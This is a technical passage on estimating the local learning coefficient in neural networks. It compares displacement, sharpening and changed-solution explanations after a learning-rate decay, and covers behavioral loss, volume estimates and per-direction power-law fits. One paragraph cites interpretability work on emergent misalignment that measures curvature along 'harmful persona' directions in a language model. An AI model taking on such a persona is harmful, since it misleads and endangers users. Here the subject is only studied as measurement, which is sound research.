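Halving ε and doubling the number of steps checks the step size separately, because the chain covers the same sampling time with less numerical error. If λ̂ falls, the original steps were too long for the steepest directions. This error is larger in a sharper valley, so the check matters most after a learning-rate decay.

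Varying γ takes more compute, since each value needs a new set of chains, and a weak γ makes the chains more likely to escape. At a displaced checkpoint, a weaker γ also lets the chain recover more of the excess loss, which lowers λ̂. The gap between A and B may therefore widen even if sharpening is present, so it is better to settle both checkpoints before varying γ.

### Measuring distance from the checkpoint's own outputs

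All of these tests use the training loss. The alternative is the behavioral loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which has its minimum at the checkpoint. They average the squared distance between the outputs of the checkpoint and a perturbed copy on the same inputs. For language models, they suggest using the KL divergence instead.

The sampler needs few changes. Each step requires one extra forward pass to compute the checkpoint's own outputs, unless they have been stored. The baseline loss is exactly zero on every batch, so it adds no sampling error, and λ̂ can't be negative. The disadvantage is that negative values can no longer be used to detect that a chain has escaped.

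In a quadratic valley, the behavioral estimate is 500 at both A and B if the rise came only from displacement. If the solution changed, the gap between them should remain. Sharpening affects this estimate as it does the usual one, because the sampler still has to explore the valley with a finite γ and a finite chain.

Displacement can still affect the behavioral estimate, which uses a loss measured against the checkpoint's own outputs. Suppose a model outputs w² and the right answer is 0. The squared-error loss is w⁴, and λ at the minimum is 1/4. At a checkpoint displaced to w = δ, the behavioral loss is (w² − δ²)², which is approximately 4δ²(w − δ)² near the checkpoint. The loss is quadratic there, so this direction contributes 1/2 if nβ is large enough to resolve it. Jitter in degenerate directions can therefore raise the behavioral estimate. After a learning-rate decay, that estimate may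 fall while the usual estimate, which uses the training loss, rises.

Using the behavioral loss also changes what the coefficient means, because this loss depends on the inputs but not on the correct answers. With the KL divergence, it equals, up to a constant, the training loss the model would have if the checkpoint had generated the labels. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* defines the LLC for a local minimum of any loss function, so this is a legitimate coefficient, but Watanabe's free energy formula for the real data no longer applies to it.

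The training-loss coefficient and the behavioral coefficient can differ even at a true minimum. Suppose a model outputs cos w and sin w on two inputs, both labeled 0. The training loss is the same for every w, so λ = 0. The outputs do change with w, and the behavioral coefficient is 1/2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the behavioral coefficient is always at least as large as the training-loss coefficient, because keeping the same outputs is a stricter requirement than keeping the same loss.

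That argument covers which weights have exactly zero behavioral loss, but not how quickly the loss grows around them. If a model outputs w² and the label is −1, the training loss has its minimum at w = 0 and rises above it by 2w² + w⁴, so its λ is 1/2. The behavioral loss is w⁴, so its λ is 1/4. The order of the two coefficients can therefore reverse when a network can't fit its data perfectly, which is the case for language models.

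#### Estimating volume instead of an exponent

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* uses the KL divergence to estimate the volume of the region around a checkpoint, without Langevin sampling. The method picks a random direction from the checkpoint and finds the distance at which the divergence reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01. It repeats this for about 100 directions. The region includes only points that a straight line from the checkpoint can reach without crossing the cutoff.

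In n dimensions, the volume formula raises each distance to the power n, so a few unusually flat directions hold almost all the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them. The estimate is unbiased but typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. The paper improves it by using Adam's running average of squared gradients to sample flat directions more often. Large overestimates are very unlikely, so the larger of two estimates is usually more accurate.

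The paper measures volume under the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the weights, which keeps it finite in flat directions. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of landing in the region at random was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume shrank smoothly over most of training, as expected if the network was learning more. In a small image classifier trained to do badly on a separate "poison" set, the volume was larger than in a normal network for much of training. It became smaller after about 30,000 steps, around when the validation and poison losses diverged strongly.

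This method avoids most of the displacement problem because it doesn't require the checkpoint to be at a minimum, and it takes only a few forward passes per direction. But volume depends on curvature as well as degeneracy. If the curvature in 1,000 quadratic directions quadruples, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 10^301 even though λ doesn't change. A fall in volume after a learning-rate decay could therefore be due to sharpening alone.

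Varying the cutoff may not recover the exponent. For Pythia, the log of the volume grew with the log of the cutoff at a slope of about n/2, the value for a landscape with no degeneracy, but LLC estimates are lower. The paper suggests that the KL divergence is less degenerate than the loss, or that the Gaussian distribution hides the flat directions.

Sampling a finite number of random directions can also produce a slope of n/2 at a degenerate minimum. For the loss w₁² in two dimensions, λ is 1/2. But along any fixed line that isn't exactly flat, the distance at which the loss reaches the cutoff grows as the square root of the cutoff. A finite sample of such lines therefore gives a volume estimate proportional to the cutoff, and a slope of 1, which is n/2 here. So a measured slope of n/2 is weak evidence against degeneracy.

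#### Measuring the order of a single direction

When a particular direction is suspect, researchers can measure its order directly by moving the weights along it and fitting a power law to the increase in loss. An exponent of 2 means that the direction is quadratic, and a higher exponent means that it is degenerate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this in a 14-billion-parameter language model, using a behavioral loss and directions connected with a harmful persona.

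The fitted exponent was 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random directions, while a quartic direction planted as a control gave 4.00. The persona directions had 6.92 times the total curvature of the random ones. The fit therefore separates steepness from degeneracy, which λ̂ often mixes, but it covers only the chosen directions. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is exactly flat along both axes and has an exponent of 6 along the diagonal, but none of these results alone gives the true λ of 1/4.

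*Dead Directions* (2026) derives a related test from the Fisher information, which is the curvature of the KL divergence between nearby models. If the divergence along a direction grows as the distance from the degenerate point to the power 2k, the Fisher information along that direction shrinks as the distance to the power 2(k − 1) as the model approaches the point. For a quadratic direction (k = 1), it levels off at a constant. Each direction contributes 1/(2k) to the volume exponent. A researcher could apply this test to a layer-normalization gain that seems to be collapsing.

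### Reading the results together

Learning-rate decay lowers the noise floor, which raises λ̂, and sharpening raises it too. A fall in λ̂ just after a decay therefore needs a different explanation, such as a move to a more degenerate solution.

Classifiers are an exception, because flattening after the decay can lower the estimate even though λ is the same. An escape at the later checkpoint would also lower the estimate. Settling both checkpoints and lengthening the chains helps to rule out both causes, although settling can flatten a classifier further. In networks with normalization layers, λ̂ can also drift down as the weights shrink, but this takes thousands of steps, so it does not explain an immediate fall.

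The table lists what each explanation predicts for two checkpoints, one before a learning-rate decay and one after. The gap is the difference between their estimates.

| Observation or test | Displacement | Sharpening | Changed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ̂ rises just after the decay | Predicted | Predicted, often more gradual | Possible |
| λ̂ falls just after the decay | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted if the new solution is more degenerate |
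| Settle both checkpoints | Loss falls more at the earlier one, and the gap closes | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Average K checkpoints from before the decay | Excess loss falls as 1/K, and λ̂ rises | Little change | Little change |
| Raise nβ, with γ in proportion | λ̂ falls in a straight line, faster at the earlier checkpoint | Little change | Little change, or a slow rise as finer structure appears |
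| Weaken γ or lengthen chains, after settling | No gap left | Gap shrinks | Gap stays once chains have settled |
| Use a behavioral loss | Gap mostly closes, and can reverse | Gap stays | Gap stays if the two functions differ in degeneracy |
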